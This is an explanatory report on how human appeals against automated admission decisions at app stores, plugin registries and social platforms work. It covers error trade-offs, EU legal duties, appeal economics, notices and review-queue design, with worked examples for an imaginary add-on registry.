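# Human appeals against automated admission decisions, and how their rulings can change the review rules

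## Automated admission and the purpose of a human appeal

An admission decision determines whether a person's submission may enter or stay in a store, platform or registry. Operators increasingly leave this decision to a classifier, an automated system that scores or judges each submission. Many operators, some because the law requires it, also let people whose submissions were rejected file an appeal, a request for a human to review the decision. The reviewer's decision on the appeal, with its recorded reasons, is a ruling. Operators can use rulings to fix the rules and the classifier as well as to settle individual disputes.

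A developer submits a budgeting app to Apple's App Store, where people and automated tools check every new app and update before release. In most of the world the store is the only real route onto an iPhone (Burkhardt, 2026, *Apple needs a better solution for the App Store's vibe coding flood*), so a rejection shuts the app out of nearly the whole iPhone market. When someone posts a photograph on Facebook, it appears at once, and the decision is whether it may stay up. When a developer publishes a new version of a plugin, an add-on for the website software WordPress, the plugin directory at WordPress.org holds it back for some hours while AI models analyze the changes. A bad result keeps the new version from the websites that run the plugin.

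Decisions about people, such as whether a university admits an applicant, raise the same questions about error and review. This report covers them only where a law or evidence about them is relevant to appeals more generally.

### More submissions and more automated review

The pressure is visible at WordPress.org, where reviewers publish the state of their queue. *Update on the status of the team* (2026), a post by the directory's Plugins Team, reports that developers submitted about 700 new plugins a week in May 2026, five times as many as in 2024. The backlog had peaked at roughly 1,050 plugins in mid-April. The team cleared it within weeks, with the help of three new reviewers and AI-assisted checks. It carried out nearly 3,000 first reviews in May, up from around 1,100 a year earlier. The team says that the tools support reviewers and do not replace them.

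Apple's store has had a similar surge. It gained around 600,000 new apps in 2025, 30% more than in 2024, and TechSpot (2026) reported that it was on course to gain more than a million in 2026. Most of the growth comes from people with little or no coding experience who use AI tools such as Replit and Bolt.new. These newcomers are presumably less likely to have read the rules. Apple said at its June 2026 developer conference that it receives over 1,000 apps an hour, but this is weak evidence of growth because the 9.1 million submissions for 2025 in Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) already come to about 1,040 an hour. Waiting times are better evidence of strain. In Mobilegamer.biz's *App Store review times are being dragged down* (2026), anonymous game studios described reviews that stretched from a day or two to several weeks.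 They saw no similar slowdown at Google's store, so volume alone probably does not explain the delays.

On social media, the bigger change is in who does the reviewing. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said in June 2026 that AI did half of its content review. Meta reportedly wants AI to do more than 90% of the work for some formats by the end of the year. Meta (2026) has also said that people will keep a key role in the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts. For a growing number of users, then, a human first sees the case on appeal.

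Meta and some of its employees disagree about how well its AI systems moderate content. Employees told the Guardian in November that the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and that users now find it harder to get a bad removal reversed. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more violations. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) gives both accounts, and both could be right. Average performance across all languages and topics can improve while decisions on subtle cases, where a human appeal is most useful, get worse.

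### One release through the pipeline

WordPress.org documents nearly every step of its process, so a plugin release is a good example. Suppose an author uploads version 2.4 of a contact-form plugin. Since June 2026, every release has had to go through a cooldown before the update service offers it to websites. *Protect The Shire* (2026) announced a 24-hour cooldown, which was down to 6 hours by the time *Automated security review for plugin releases* (Perez, 2026) described the full system that summer.

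During the cooldown, several AI models and a security scanner, Jetpack Scan, analyze what has changed. The system cross-checks their results and merges them into findings, each with a risk score. The classifier rejects a release if its highest score is above a threshold. If version 2.4 stays below the threshold, it goes out as usual and the author hears nothing. Otherwise the system blocks it at once and emails everyone who can commit code to the plugin. The email gives the highest score, a short summary of each finding, and the file and line concerned, according to *Automated Security Review*, the directory's handbook page for authors.

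Other pipelines differ in their middle steps. Simple mechanical checks, such as whether a file opens, often come first. The classifier may be a trained model that outputs a number, or a language model that takes written rules as input and returns a verdict with reasons. Many operators, including Apple, also have a person review the result before a submission is rejected.

WordPress.org deliberately left that person out of its release checks. On July 28, 2026, someone committed a backdoor, a hidden way in for an attacker, to a plugin with around 20,000 active installations. The automated review gave the release a high score, but a high score alone did not stop distribution then. Luckily, the cooldown was still running, and the Plugins Team closed the plugin to downloads 26 minutes after the security firm Wordfence alerted it. Perez concluded that a block should not have to wait for someone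 on the team to be available.

That is a sensible conclusion for malware, but it means a wrongly blocked author doesn't reach a human until the appeal. To appeal, the author replies to the email and explains why the finding does not apply. A member of the Plugins Team then reviews the case and rules on it. If the finding was wrong, the team can unblock version 2.4 without changes.

In the last stage, the operator changes the rules. It can reword a written rule, file the case for use by later reviewers and models, or retrain the model. WordPress.org tells authors that their reports of false positives directly improve the review's accuracy, but it does not explain how.

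### Two kinds of error and one threshold

A wrongful rejection turns away a submission that the rules, correctly applied, would admit, and a wrongful admission lets in one that they would reject. No threshold separates good submissions from bad ones cleanly, because their scores overlap. For example, a legitimate backup plugin and one that steals data both copy files to a remote server. Raising the threshold therefore reduces wrongful rejections but increases wrongful admissions, and lowering it does the opposite.

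Where the threshold should sit depends on what each error costs. Let *p* be the probability that a submission breaks the rules, *A* the harm of a wrongful admission and *R* the harm of a wrongful rejection. Rejection does less expected harm than admission when

*p* × *A* > (1 − *p*) × *R*, which is the same as *p* > *R* / (*R* + *A*).

If malware does nine times the harm of a wrongly blocked release, the operator should block at anything above a 10% chance of malware, or only above 50% if the two harms are equal. This assumes the score is a calibrated probability, which raw scores often are not. An appeal that works lowers *R* by turning an exclusion into a delay, so it can justify a stricter threshold. But that argument fails for everyone who does not appeal, or who gets an answer too late for it to matter.

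In January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that its filters would need much higher confidence before they took content down. He admitted that "this is a trade-off", in which Meta would catch less bad material but also take down fewer innocent people's posts (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2025). By the end of March Meta had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). Over the same months the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook, roughly its share of what people view, rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta attributed this partly to users sharing more of it and partly to its own effort to make fewer mistakes. By the next quarter it had cut US mistakes by more than 75%, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributed a rise in violent content on Facebook directly to the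 effort to reduce mistakes.

Most other categories barely changed, and Meta had also switched off some of its most error-prone systems and added layers of review. The episode is therefore good evidence that reducing one kind of error increases the other, but a poor basis for estimating by how much. An operator needs a better classifier to reduce both at once, and Meta says it now has one.

### An example registry

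Calculating the trade-off requires knowing the truth about every submission, which is impossible for a real registry. This example therefore uses an imaginary registry of software add-ons that receives 100,000 submissions a month.

| | Admitted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with the rules | 89,100 | 1,000 | 90,100 |
| Breaks the rules | 900 | 9,000 | 9,900 |
| Total | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

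One in ten of the registry's rejections is wrong. That is close to real practice. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct. As a share of all the add-ons that comply, however, the registry's wrong rejections are only about 1.1%. It also admits about 9% of the add-ons that break the rules.

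Suppose the registry raised its threshold to admit another 1,000 add-ons, and 400 of them complied. Only a tenth of all rejected add-ons comply, but a higher share is expected near the threshold, where the doubtful cases are. Wrongful rejections would fall from 1,000 to 600, and wrongful admissions would rise from 900 to 1,500. Whether this is an improvement depends on *A* and *R*, not just on the number of errors.

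With the threshold unchanged, developers appeal 1,200 of the 10,000 rejections. The staff of a real registry would see that number and the bottom row of the table, but not the rows above it.

### Correcting the case and informing the rules

*User Appeals*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), gives several reasons to offer appeals: they correct mistakes, give people a hearing, and show how well users understand the rules. These reasons give an appeal system two main jobs. It should correct the decision in the current case, and it should inform the rules so that later cases like it are decided correctly without an appeal.

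The two jobs can conflict. Say the example registry forbids add-ons that fetch code from an outside server and run it, because an author could swap in something malicious after the review. A volunteer's add-on does this. She has a clean record of eight years, the server is her own, and several small clinics would lose their booking pages if the add-on were removed. A reviewer lets it stay for a month while she rewrites it. That is easy to defend as a decision about her, but a general rule allowing outside code whenever the author controls the server would also admit attackers, who control their own servers. A reviewer who expects the decision to become that rule may refuse her the month, and the clinics would then lose their booking pages.

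A platform can show a user leniency without changing the rule. Meta does something similar with penalties. On a recommendation from the Oversight Board, the outside body that reviews some of its decisions, Meta lets users erase a first strike for a less severe violation by completing a short course on the policy. It has removed more than two million strikes this way, and nearly half of the users who answered its questions said they had not known the rule. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) reviews research with similar findings, in which users often first learn of a rule when they break it, often by accident.

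The WordPress.org handbook advises blocked authors that publishing a fixed version is almost always faster than waiting for an appeal. This is practical advice when the release is sound, because the author can just change the harmless line that triggered the block. But then no one rules on the block, and unless the author also reports the false positive, the next person to write that line will be blocked too.

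### The silence of the wrongly admitted

Authors appeal only when a registry rejects their work, so the 900 wrongful admissions in the example registry produce no appeals, and 9,000 would produce none either. Friedman (2026), in *The App Store review process needs fixing*, cites several scam apps that passed Apple's review, including a fake version of the password manager LastPass. The makers of such apps have good reason not to report the mistake. Some submissions are also admitted correctly and changed later. In 2025 Apple removed nearly 59,000 apps that developers had altered for fraud after review.

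Other people can complain on the victims' behalf to a limited extent. TSPA describes reporter appeals, in which someone who flagged a post objects to the platform's decision to leave it up. This works tolerably for a post, which anyone can see, but badly for an add-on that copies passwords in the background, because the people it harms haven't noticed it doing so.

An operator that adjusts its rules only in response to appeals will therefore tend to loosen them. Each successful appeal suggests that some rule or threshold is too strict, but hardly any appeal suggests that one is too lax. The loosening looks like progress because it leads to fewer rejections and so fewer appeals, while wrongful admissions accumulate uncounted.

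The remedy is an audit, in which the operator picks a sample of decisions without regard to who appealed and has it reviewed again. To estimate its wrongful removals, Meta has people label a sample, and a third reviewer breaks the tie when two disagree. The example registry would have to do the same with the add-ons it admitted, which is tedious because only one in a hundred is a mistake. A reviewer who checked 1,000 at random would find about ten mistakes.

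## Deciding what can be appealed, by whom and on what notice

An operator designing an appeals process first needs to know what the law requires, which depends mostly on where its users live and whether it is judging the users themselves or their content.

### Legal duties toward people who post and publish

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) governs online services that carry other people's content. Under Article 17 of its final text (Council of the EU, 2022), a hosting service of any size that removes or demotes content, stops payments or suspends an account must give the affected user "a clear and specific statement of reasons". The duty applies whether the service thinks the content is illegal or against its own terms. It does not cover deceptive bulk advertising or users whose contact details the service does not have.

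Article 20 creates the appeal by requiring online platforms to accept complaints electronically and free of charge for at least six months after the user learns of the decision. People who reported illegal content can also complain if the platform leaves it up. Platforms must decide complaints under "the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not by automation alone. This rules out a system that no person oversees, but it is less clear that a person must read every case, because staff can supervise a model that drafts all the rulings.

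Under Article 21, users can also take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified, even if they haven't complained to the platform first. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in highly complex disputes, and its decision is not binding on either side. Users pay little or nothing, and a platform that loses pays the body's fees. The later section on social media covers the results.

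Articles 20 and 21 exempt small companies, roughly those with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover, unless their platform is very large. A registry with ten employees would therefore have to explain its rejections but not hear appeals against them. The law is less clear about submissions that were never published. Husovec (2024), in *Fair Moderation Process*, notes that the DSA's procedural rights apply only to the decisions listed in Article 17. Apple distinguishes its review before publication from moderation.

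The EU's 2019 platform-to-business (P2B) regulation covers companies that sell through marketplaces and app stores. It requires platforms to give reasons when they restrict or suspend a business, to give usually 30 days' warning before ending its access altogether, and, unless they are small, to run a free internal complaint system. In November 2025 the Commission proposed repealing it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The Council of the EU announced the member states' position on the package on October 21, 2026 (*Digital rulebook*). Final negotiations have to wait for Parliament to agree its own position (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*), so P2B remains in force.

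Repealing P2B is complicated because other laws rely on it. Göhsl (2026), in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus*, notes that the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms, uses P2B's definitions. A legislative tracker, BILL's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, lists a transitional clause that would keep the provisions other laws refer to until the end of 2032 at the latest, but developers cannot be sure that these include the complaint system.

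### Legal duties toward people judged by software

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorizes it, or the person explicitly consents to it. An organization that relies on contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

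Article 22 may still apply if a clerk approves the software's output. In SCHUFA (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Rejecting a hobby add-on would rarely have significant enough effects for the article to apply, but closing the account of someone who earns a living from the store might. The Digital Omnibus would amend this article too, but that change is not yet law either.

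The UK has already loosened its version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since February 2026. Organizations can now make significant automated decisions on most lawful grounds, and the tighter restrictions apply mainly to sensitive data, such as health records. Organizations must tell people about such decisions, let them make representations and contest the outcome, and provide human intervention on request. A decision counts as solely automated if it involved no "meaningful human involvement", so having a person routinely approve decisions without reviewing them should not be enough.

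The EU's AI Act classes software that determines admission to schools, universities or vocational training as high-risk. Such systems need human oversight, and under Article 26(11) the institution must tell applicants that it is using one. Article 86 gives people seriously affected by a decision a right to an explanation of its main elements and the system's role in it. The Act does not provide an appeal on the merits, so a rejected applicant who wants one must rely on the GDPR, national law or the university's own procedure.

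The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but a separate omnibus for the AI Act has postponed them. The amending law entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* reports that the agreement on this law set fixed dates for the duty to inform people. Hyperight's *EU’s “Digital Omnibus” Passes* reported that Parliament entered the talks with December 2, 2027 as its date for the listed high-risk uses.

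### The Commission's case against Meta's appeal form

A platform can offer an appeal that formally meets legal requirements but is nearly useless. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (October 2025), the European Commission said that Facebook and Instagram appeared not to let users challenge moderation decisions effectively. RTÉ reported that users did not seem able to explain their appeals or provide supporting evidence. Someone who had lost a Facebook page, for example, could not attach a document proving that it was theirs.

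Meta settled with the European Commission, which on November 30, 2026 made the company's promises legally binding and gave it four months to carry them out (*Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) lists among them a text box for explaining an appeal and room for up to three files.

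These are improvements, but a text box helps only if someone reads the text entered in it. In *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (Ströbele Romero, 2026), Martha Dimitratou, whose organization Repro Uncensored tracks online censorship, says Meta should disclose who examines the new evidence and how much of that work it automates. Dimitratou also wants deadlines for lifting wrongful suspensions. The Commission said that closing this part of the case did not mean it had found Meta compliant with all the rules on reporting content.

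### Which decisions, and who may challenge them

The simplest eligibility rule lets people appeal every rejection but varies how much review each appeal gets. Some scholars argue that the law should work this way, with elaborate procedures for account terminations and lighter ones for measures such as labels on sensitive content. Husovec agrees to a limited extent. In a software registry, a ban on an author deserves a fuller hearing than a failed check on whether a file opens. But the author should be able to contest the file check too, because simple checks have bugs and each bug can affect thousands of submissions.

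Appeals against rejections don't correct wrongful admissions, so the operator also has to decide whether outsiders may challenge an admission. The DSA gives this right to people who reported content as illegal, and the European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* confirms that they can contest a platform's rejection of their report. Someone who reports only a breach of the platform's terms does not have this right. Meta has promised to separate these two kinds of report more clearly, which should make it easier for users to choose the one they can appeal.

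A registry also has good reason to accept challenges from anyone who can identify a specific version of an add-on and its harmful behavior. Rivals could use challenges to keep a competitor out, so the registry can let the author reply and leave the add-on available while it considers the challenge, unless the evidence suggests serious harm. It can also give priority to security researchers with a record of accurate reports. The DSA similarly requires platforms to prioritize reports from "trusted flaggers", which are expert organizations.

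### Deadlines, fees, evidence and resubmission

An appeal needs one deadline for the person who files it and another for the operator. The DSA sets a specific period only for the first, which must be at least six months. For the second, it requires platforms to be "timely" and to tell complainants the result "without undue delay", so Dimitratou wants the Commission to press for specific deadlines. The right deadline for the operator depends on how quickly admission loses its value. For example, an appeal about a post on tomorrow's protest is more urgent than one about an add-on for archiving old photographs.

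A long filing window also requires the operator to keep records. If the example registry accepts appeals for six months, it must store each rejected version for at least that long, along with the classifier's output and the rules in force at the time of rejection. Otherwise the reviewer may judge a different file under different rules.

Platforms covered by Article 20 cannot charge for an internal appeal. To limit misuse, Article 23 instead requires them, after a warning, to temporarily stop processing complaints from anyone who frequently files "manifestly unfounded" ones. An operator outside these rules could charge a fee or take a deposit that it returns if the appeal succeeds.

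An appeal may include evidence that the classifier did not have. Suppose the registry rejects an add-on for using a bank's logo, and on appeal the developer produces a license from the bank. The add-on should be admitted, even though the classifier's decision was reasonable given the original file. Refusing new evidence would keep out submissions that comply with the operator's rules. When new evidence is accepted, the reviewer should record whether the original decision was wrong on the original file or only in light of that evidence, so that reasonable decisions aren't counted as classifier errors.

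Often the quickest remedy is to change the submission and send it in again, as WordPress.org advises blocked plugin authors to do. This suits a developer who can rewrite one line, but not a photographer who needs a picture accepted unchanged. Resubmission also encourages repeated attempts. If a bad add-on had an independent 10% chance of getting past an inconsistent classifier on each attempt, it would have about a 65% chance of getting through in ten attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰). An operator can prevent this by carrying earlier findings over to the new version and sending unchanged files to the appeal queue. It could also add a box marked "I have fixed this, but I think the finding was wrong", so that an author who resubmits can still report the error.

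### Shavell's model and the people who never appeal

The standard economic case for appeals comes from Steven Shavell's *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (1995). Shavell assumes that losing parties often know something about whether the court made a mistake, and that appeal judges can often recognize mistakes. People with good claims therefore expect to win more often than people with bad ones. Because appealing takes time and money, the right level of cost can deter weak claims without deterring strong ones. The appeal court then hears mostly strong claims and corrects errors more cheaply than it could by reviewing cases at random. If appealing costs too little or too much for this to work, the state can charge a fee or pay a subsidy.

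The example registry shows the attraction. Its 1,200 monthly appeals include 500 wrongful rejections, whereas 1,200 rejections picked at random would include about 120.

Suppose an author believes that an appeal has a probability *q* of success, that admission is worth *V*, and that appealing costs *C*. An author who cares only about the money appeals when

*q* × *V* > *C*.

In the registry, wrongly rejected authors who appeal win 90% of the time (450 of 500), and rightly rejected authors who appeal win 5% of the time (35 of 700). If admission were worth $1,000 to everyone and authors knew these odds, an appeal would be worth $900 to the first group and $50 to the second. A $100 fee would then deter all 700 weak appeals and none of the 500 good ones.

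That result depends on admission being worth the same to everyone, which is rarely true. The people with the worst claims may have the most to gain:

| Author | Value of admission | Chance of winning | Expected gain from appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist, wrongly rejected | $40 | 90% | $36 |
| Small business, wrongly rejected | $1,000 | 90% | $900 |
| Scammer, rightly rejected | $5,000 | 5% | $250 |

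Here the $100 fee deters only the hobbyist. A refundable deposit does better, because people with good claims usually get it back. With a $300 deposit, the hobbyist expects to lose $30 and gain $36, while the scammer expects to lose $285 and gain $250. In theory only the hobbyist would appeal, but in practice few hobbyists would stake $300 on an add-on worth $40 to them. A better filter is to ask each appellant to answer the specific finding, which is easy for someone who has an answer.

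The registry's other problem is the 500 wrongly rejected authors who do not appeal. Shavell's model can explain why they don't if their add-ons are worth little or they expect to lose. But some may not realize that the decision was wrong, and others may never have read the notice. Confusing forms also put people off, whether or not their case is strong. Ströbele Romero recounts that the Commission found Meta's process for reporting illegal content, which took 11 to 20 clicks, so long and demanding that many users gave up partway.

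US health insurance offers a rough test, because government auditors have checked refusals whether or not anyone appealed. The health department's inspector general examined a sample of refusals to approve care in advance for a 2022 report on Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of public insurance for older Americans. It found that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. The health research group KFF found in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 50 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2023* (2025) that patients or their doctors appealed just under 12% of refusals, and that insurers wholly or partly reversed about 82% of the refusals that were appealed.

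Shavell's basic idea fits this evidence well, since the refusals that people appealed were far more likely than average to be wrong. Yet successful appeals amounted to less than 10% of all refusals, while auditors judged 13% to be wrong. The true gap is probably larger, because some reversals were partial or followed new paperwork, though the two figures come from different years. If many people do not appeal when their medical care is at stake, a registry should expect that many authors whose free add-ons are rejected won't appeal either. Making appeals easier would help, but it would not show that the remaining rejections were correct.

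### A notice that the author can answer

The notice strongly affects whether people appeal and whether they can say anything useful. "Your add-on violates our policies" leaves the author to guess the reason. A better notice from the example registry might read: "An automated check rejected version 3.1 under rule 12, which forbids running code from outside servers. Line 212 of loader.js downloads a script and runs it. If the script is part of your package, or line 212 never runs, tell us here by June 4. You can attach files, and a person will review your appeal."

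Article 17 of the DSA requires most of this. The notice must state what the restriction is and, where relevant, how long it lasts and where it applies. It must give the facts behind the decision, the law or term at issue, and an explanation of why the content breaches it. It must also disclose whether automation detected the content or helped make the decision, and explain how the user can seek redress. Under the DSA, this information should reasonably allow the user to exercise those redress options.

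A classifier that outputs only a score can't meet this standard without another step that identifies what in the submission broke which rule. A language model can write an explanation, but the explanation may not describe what caused its verdict. The notice should therefore be based on facts that the author and the reviewer can both check, such as a line of code or a timestamp in a video.

Detail also helps attackers adjust their next attempt. The DSA allows for this by requiring reasons to be only "as precise and specific as reasonably possible under the given circumstances". A registry could withhold its threshold and detection methods but still name the rule and the offending behavior. WordPress.org also discloses the risk score.

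Good notices can also prevent some later rejections. In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (2019), Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert analyzed 32 million Reddit posts and found that explaining removals was associated with lower odds of future removals. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots. The study was observational, so communities that explain removals may differ in other ways, but the results suggest that an operator can automate the notice even if a person must decide the appeal.

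### How people judge an appeal process

In *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"* (2020), a large online experiment on social media moderation, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios gave participants different forms of appeal against an unfavorable automated decision and compared them with a group that had none. None of the appeal designs made participants see the decision as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or feel more in control.

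In their written appeals, participants disputed the particular decision, but they also objected to the rule, the use of automation, and what they saw as inconsistent enforcement. A reviewer who can only uphold or reverse one decision can do little about those broader objections. An operator should probably give users a separate way to challenge a rule and pass those challenges to the people who write it.

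In *What's the Appeal?* (2022), Lyons, Wijenayake, Miller and Velloso asked people how they would want an algorithm's decision reviewed if it significantly affected them. To measure how much each feature of a review mattered, they had participants choose between processes that varied in who did the review, how it worked and how long it took. Participants preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part, and a quick result. In a survey, they also rated human review with participation as the fairest. Their explanations mentioned dignity and being properly understood, but also the likelihood of a favorable outcome.

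These two results are compatible, because people can prefer one kind of appeal to another even if having an appeal doesn't improve their view of the original decision. The setting may matter too. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) gave 267 people a loan-approval scenario and varied the explanation, the human oversight and the ability to contest the decision. Being able to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer, and explanations made people feel better informed. The study found no evidence that human oversight had an effect of its own.

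The safest lesson for an operator is to let people explain themselves and to answer quickly. Both the participants in *What's the Appeal?* and the Commission's complaints about Meta support this. The evidence that a human reviewer makes the process feel fairer is more mixed. Perceived fairness is also a poor measure of whether an appeal works, since a friendly process can reach the wrong answer and people tend to like processes in which they expect to win. The better reason to involve a person is to catch errors that the classifier would repeat.

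## Running the queue and getting an independent second judgment

To catch the classifier's errors, a reviewer has to reach an appeal while admission still matters and judge the submission afresh instead of simply confirming the rejection. Queue order and staffing determine how long the author waits. What the reviewer sees, and when, largely determines how independent the judgment is.

### Which appeal to decide next

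The simplest order is oldest first. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *Think about it like you're a firefighter*, surveyed 110 volunteer Reddit moderators about the queue where they review posts and comments that users have reported or filters have held. Just over half of those who used the queue said they worked through it in order at least some of the time. One moderator who started with the oldest items called that "the fairer option". Others started with the newest so they could step into arguments still in progress.

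Authors understand a queue that handles appeals in arrival order, and they can't argue for a higher place in it. But a clinic whose booking page is down has to wait behind someone with a rejected icon pack. Handling the newest appeals first makes little sense, because any lasting backlog would leave the oldest ones unanswered.

An operator can instead put the most severe consequences first, such as permanent bans. TSPA notes that delays in appeals rarely affect physical safety, since appeals exist to restore harmless content, but that they can badly hurt a business that a penalty has shut down. But severity is a poor guide to urgency. A quick ruling can't undo the severe loss of an author who has already missed the trade fair where she meant to launch, while an author whose payment add-on is blocked may lose money every day. Putting continuing harm first helps the second author but makes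 the first wait longer, even though she may have the stronger complaint.

Suppose a wrongful rejection does harm *h* for every day it lasts, the appeal has a probability *q* of being right, and a reviewer needs *t* minutes to decide it. Under Smith's rule, a standard result in scheduling theory, the reviewer minimizes the total expected harm from waiting by starting with the appeals that have the highest value of

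*q* × *h* / *t*.

| Appeal | Daily harm if the rejection is wrong | Chance the appeal is right | Review time | Expected daily harm per minute of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinics' booking add-on | $200 | 40% | 40 minutes | $2.00 |
| Hobbyist's icon pack | $2 | 90% | 3 minutes | $0.60 |
| Ban on an author | $150 | 30% | 90 minutes | $0.50 |

The icon pack appeal is heard before the ban appeal, although far less is at stake, because it delays the banned author by only three minutes. But if small, easy cases keep arriving, the banned author may never get a hearing. The operator can prevent this with a time limit, for example by moving any appeal older than five working days to the front. Authors also have good reason to exaggerate *h*, so it is safer to estimate *h* from facts such as how many websites already run the add-on.

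Another option is to start with the appeals that resemble the largest number of others, since one careful ruling on a shared software library might settle forty cases. But this neglects authors with unusual add-ons, whose cases resemble no one else's.

### Staffing for ordinary days and for a faulty rule

The example registry receives 1,200 appeals a month, or an average of 60 per day over 20 working days. If each reviewer decides 30 a day, two reviewers can just keep up, with no slack. One sick day adds 30 cases to the backlog, which the pair can clear only when fewer people than usual appeal.

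Even with perfect attendance, a backlog would build up because reviewers can't use idle time from a quiet day on a busy one. If authors appeal independently, the number of appeals per day will typically vary by about eight (the square root of 60). The expected backlog would then be around 23 cases after a month and 90 after a year, and it would keep growing.

Three reviewers can decide 90 appeals a day, and ordinarily 60 arrive. If a faulty rule brings 600 extra appeals at once, the team can use its 30 spare decisions a day to clear them in 20 working days. If it handles appeals in order of arrival, an author who appeals about something unrelated just after the surge waits almost seven working days (600 ÷ 90). A fourth reviewer would cut the 20 days to 10, while two reviewers could only keep up with the ordinary appeals and would never clear the backlog.

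Deciding those 600 appeals one at a time would be a mistake anyway. Unrelated errors tend to scatter across many rules, so a sudden cluster under one rule usually has a common cause, such as a careless rewording or a bad update to the classifier. One of the Reddit moderators advised newcomers to look for "clumps of alarms", which probably mean "a bigger fire".

The rule may be sound even if appeals against it spike. TSPA warns that policy changes can cause large spikes in appeals, and some of those come from people who dislike a rule that the classifier applied correctly. Attackers could also flood the queue to get an inconvenient rule suspended. A reviewer can check the rule by judging a random sample of 20 new appeals, which takes less than a day. In an ordinary month, 500 of the registry's 1,200 appeals come from authors whose add-ons comply, so about eight of the 20 would normally be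 justified. If 18 are, the registry should suspend the rule.

Suspending a rule stops the classifier from rejecting submissions under it. How the registry should handle those submissions depends on the rule. It can admit them if the rule concerns icon sizes, but if the rule concerns malware, it should hold them for a person to check or go back to the previous version of the rule. Once the registry has corrected the rule, it should apply the new version to everything the old one rejected, whether or not the author appealed. Only half of the registry's wrongly rejected authors appeal in a normal month, so 600 justified appeals would suggest that about 600 more authors were affected by the same error but did not appeal.

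### What software can do before a person decides

Software is well suited to finding such clusters because it can group appeals that involve the same rule and similar code. It can also rank the queue and close appeals against decisions the operator has already reversed. TSPA says platforms often limit automation in appeals to setting priorities, deciding cases with the least impact on users, and turning away people who have abused the system.

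It can also stop reviewers from duplicating work. Nearly three-quarters of the moderators in Bajpai and Chandrasekharan's survey had found themselves handling the same item as a colleague, some of them frequently. Assigning each appeal to one named reviewer avoids this.

Before one ruling decides a group of cases, a person should confirm that the deciding fact is the same in each. For example, two add-ons may contain the same suspicious line, but only one of them may ever run it. Authors should also be able to explain why their case is different.

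Software can save even more time by preparing the evidence, but how it presents that evidence affects both speed and quality. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which 206 law students worked on legal complaints. AI highlighting cut their time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, whereas AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers against source documents. Those who saw retrieved passages worked faster than those who had only the full document, and did about as well. Explanations from a language model also sped people up, but people relied on the explanations too much and became less accurate.

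Both results suggest that software should point reviewers to the evidence and leave the conclusion to them. It could show the flagged code, the author's reply and the relevant clause of the rule side by side. A summary is riskier because it may leave out a detail the author's argument depends on. Reviewers also need access to information outside the queue. More than 84% of the surveyed moderators at least sometimes left the queue for more context, such as the rest of a conversation or a user's history.

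A person should decide whether the rule covers the facts, whether new evidence is believable, and whether to make an exception. The EU's Digital Services Act already forbids platforms subject to its complaint rules from leaving the decision to automation alone.

### Fresh review or deference

A reviewer can decide the case afresh, or can reverse the rejection only if it was clearly wrong. Appeal courts usually decide questions of law afresh but defer to the trial judge on the facts, because the trial judge heard the witnesses. A classifier rarely has that kind of advantage, since it usually uses the same file as the reviewer. If it also used other data, such as links between accounts, the reviewer should see that data too.

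Reviewers who defer to the automated decision let more wrongful rejections stand. In the example registry, reviewers decide afresh and grant 450 of the 500 appeals from wrongly rejected authors and 35 of the 700 from rightly rejected ones. If deferential reviewers granted 300 and 7 instead, they would keep out 28 more add-ons that break the rules, but also 150 more that comply. Deference would then do less harm overall only if a wrongful admission were more than about 5.4 times as harmful as a wrongful rejection (150 ÷ 28).

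For malware, that may well be true. But the registry can be just as cautious by having reviewers look at the file afresh and demand stronger proof that it is safe. Deferring to the classifier would also hide its mistakes, because the registry would record the 200 compliant add-ons that stayed out as correct rejections.

According to TSPA, some platforms make the appeal closely resemble the original review, which keeps the two consistent but risks repeating whatever caused the error. Others give reviewers more context, such as the author's explanation. Consistency has some value, because if reviewers and the classifier apply different standards, the same content can be removed and restored repeatedly. But it is better to fix that by correcting the rule or the classifier than by telling reviewers to agree with the classifier, which would defeat the purpose of the appeal.

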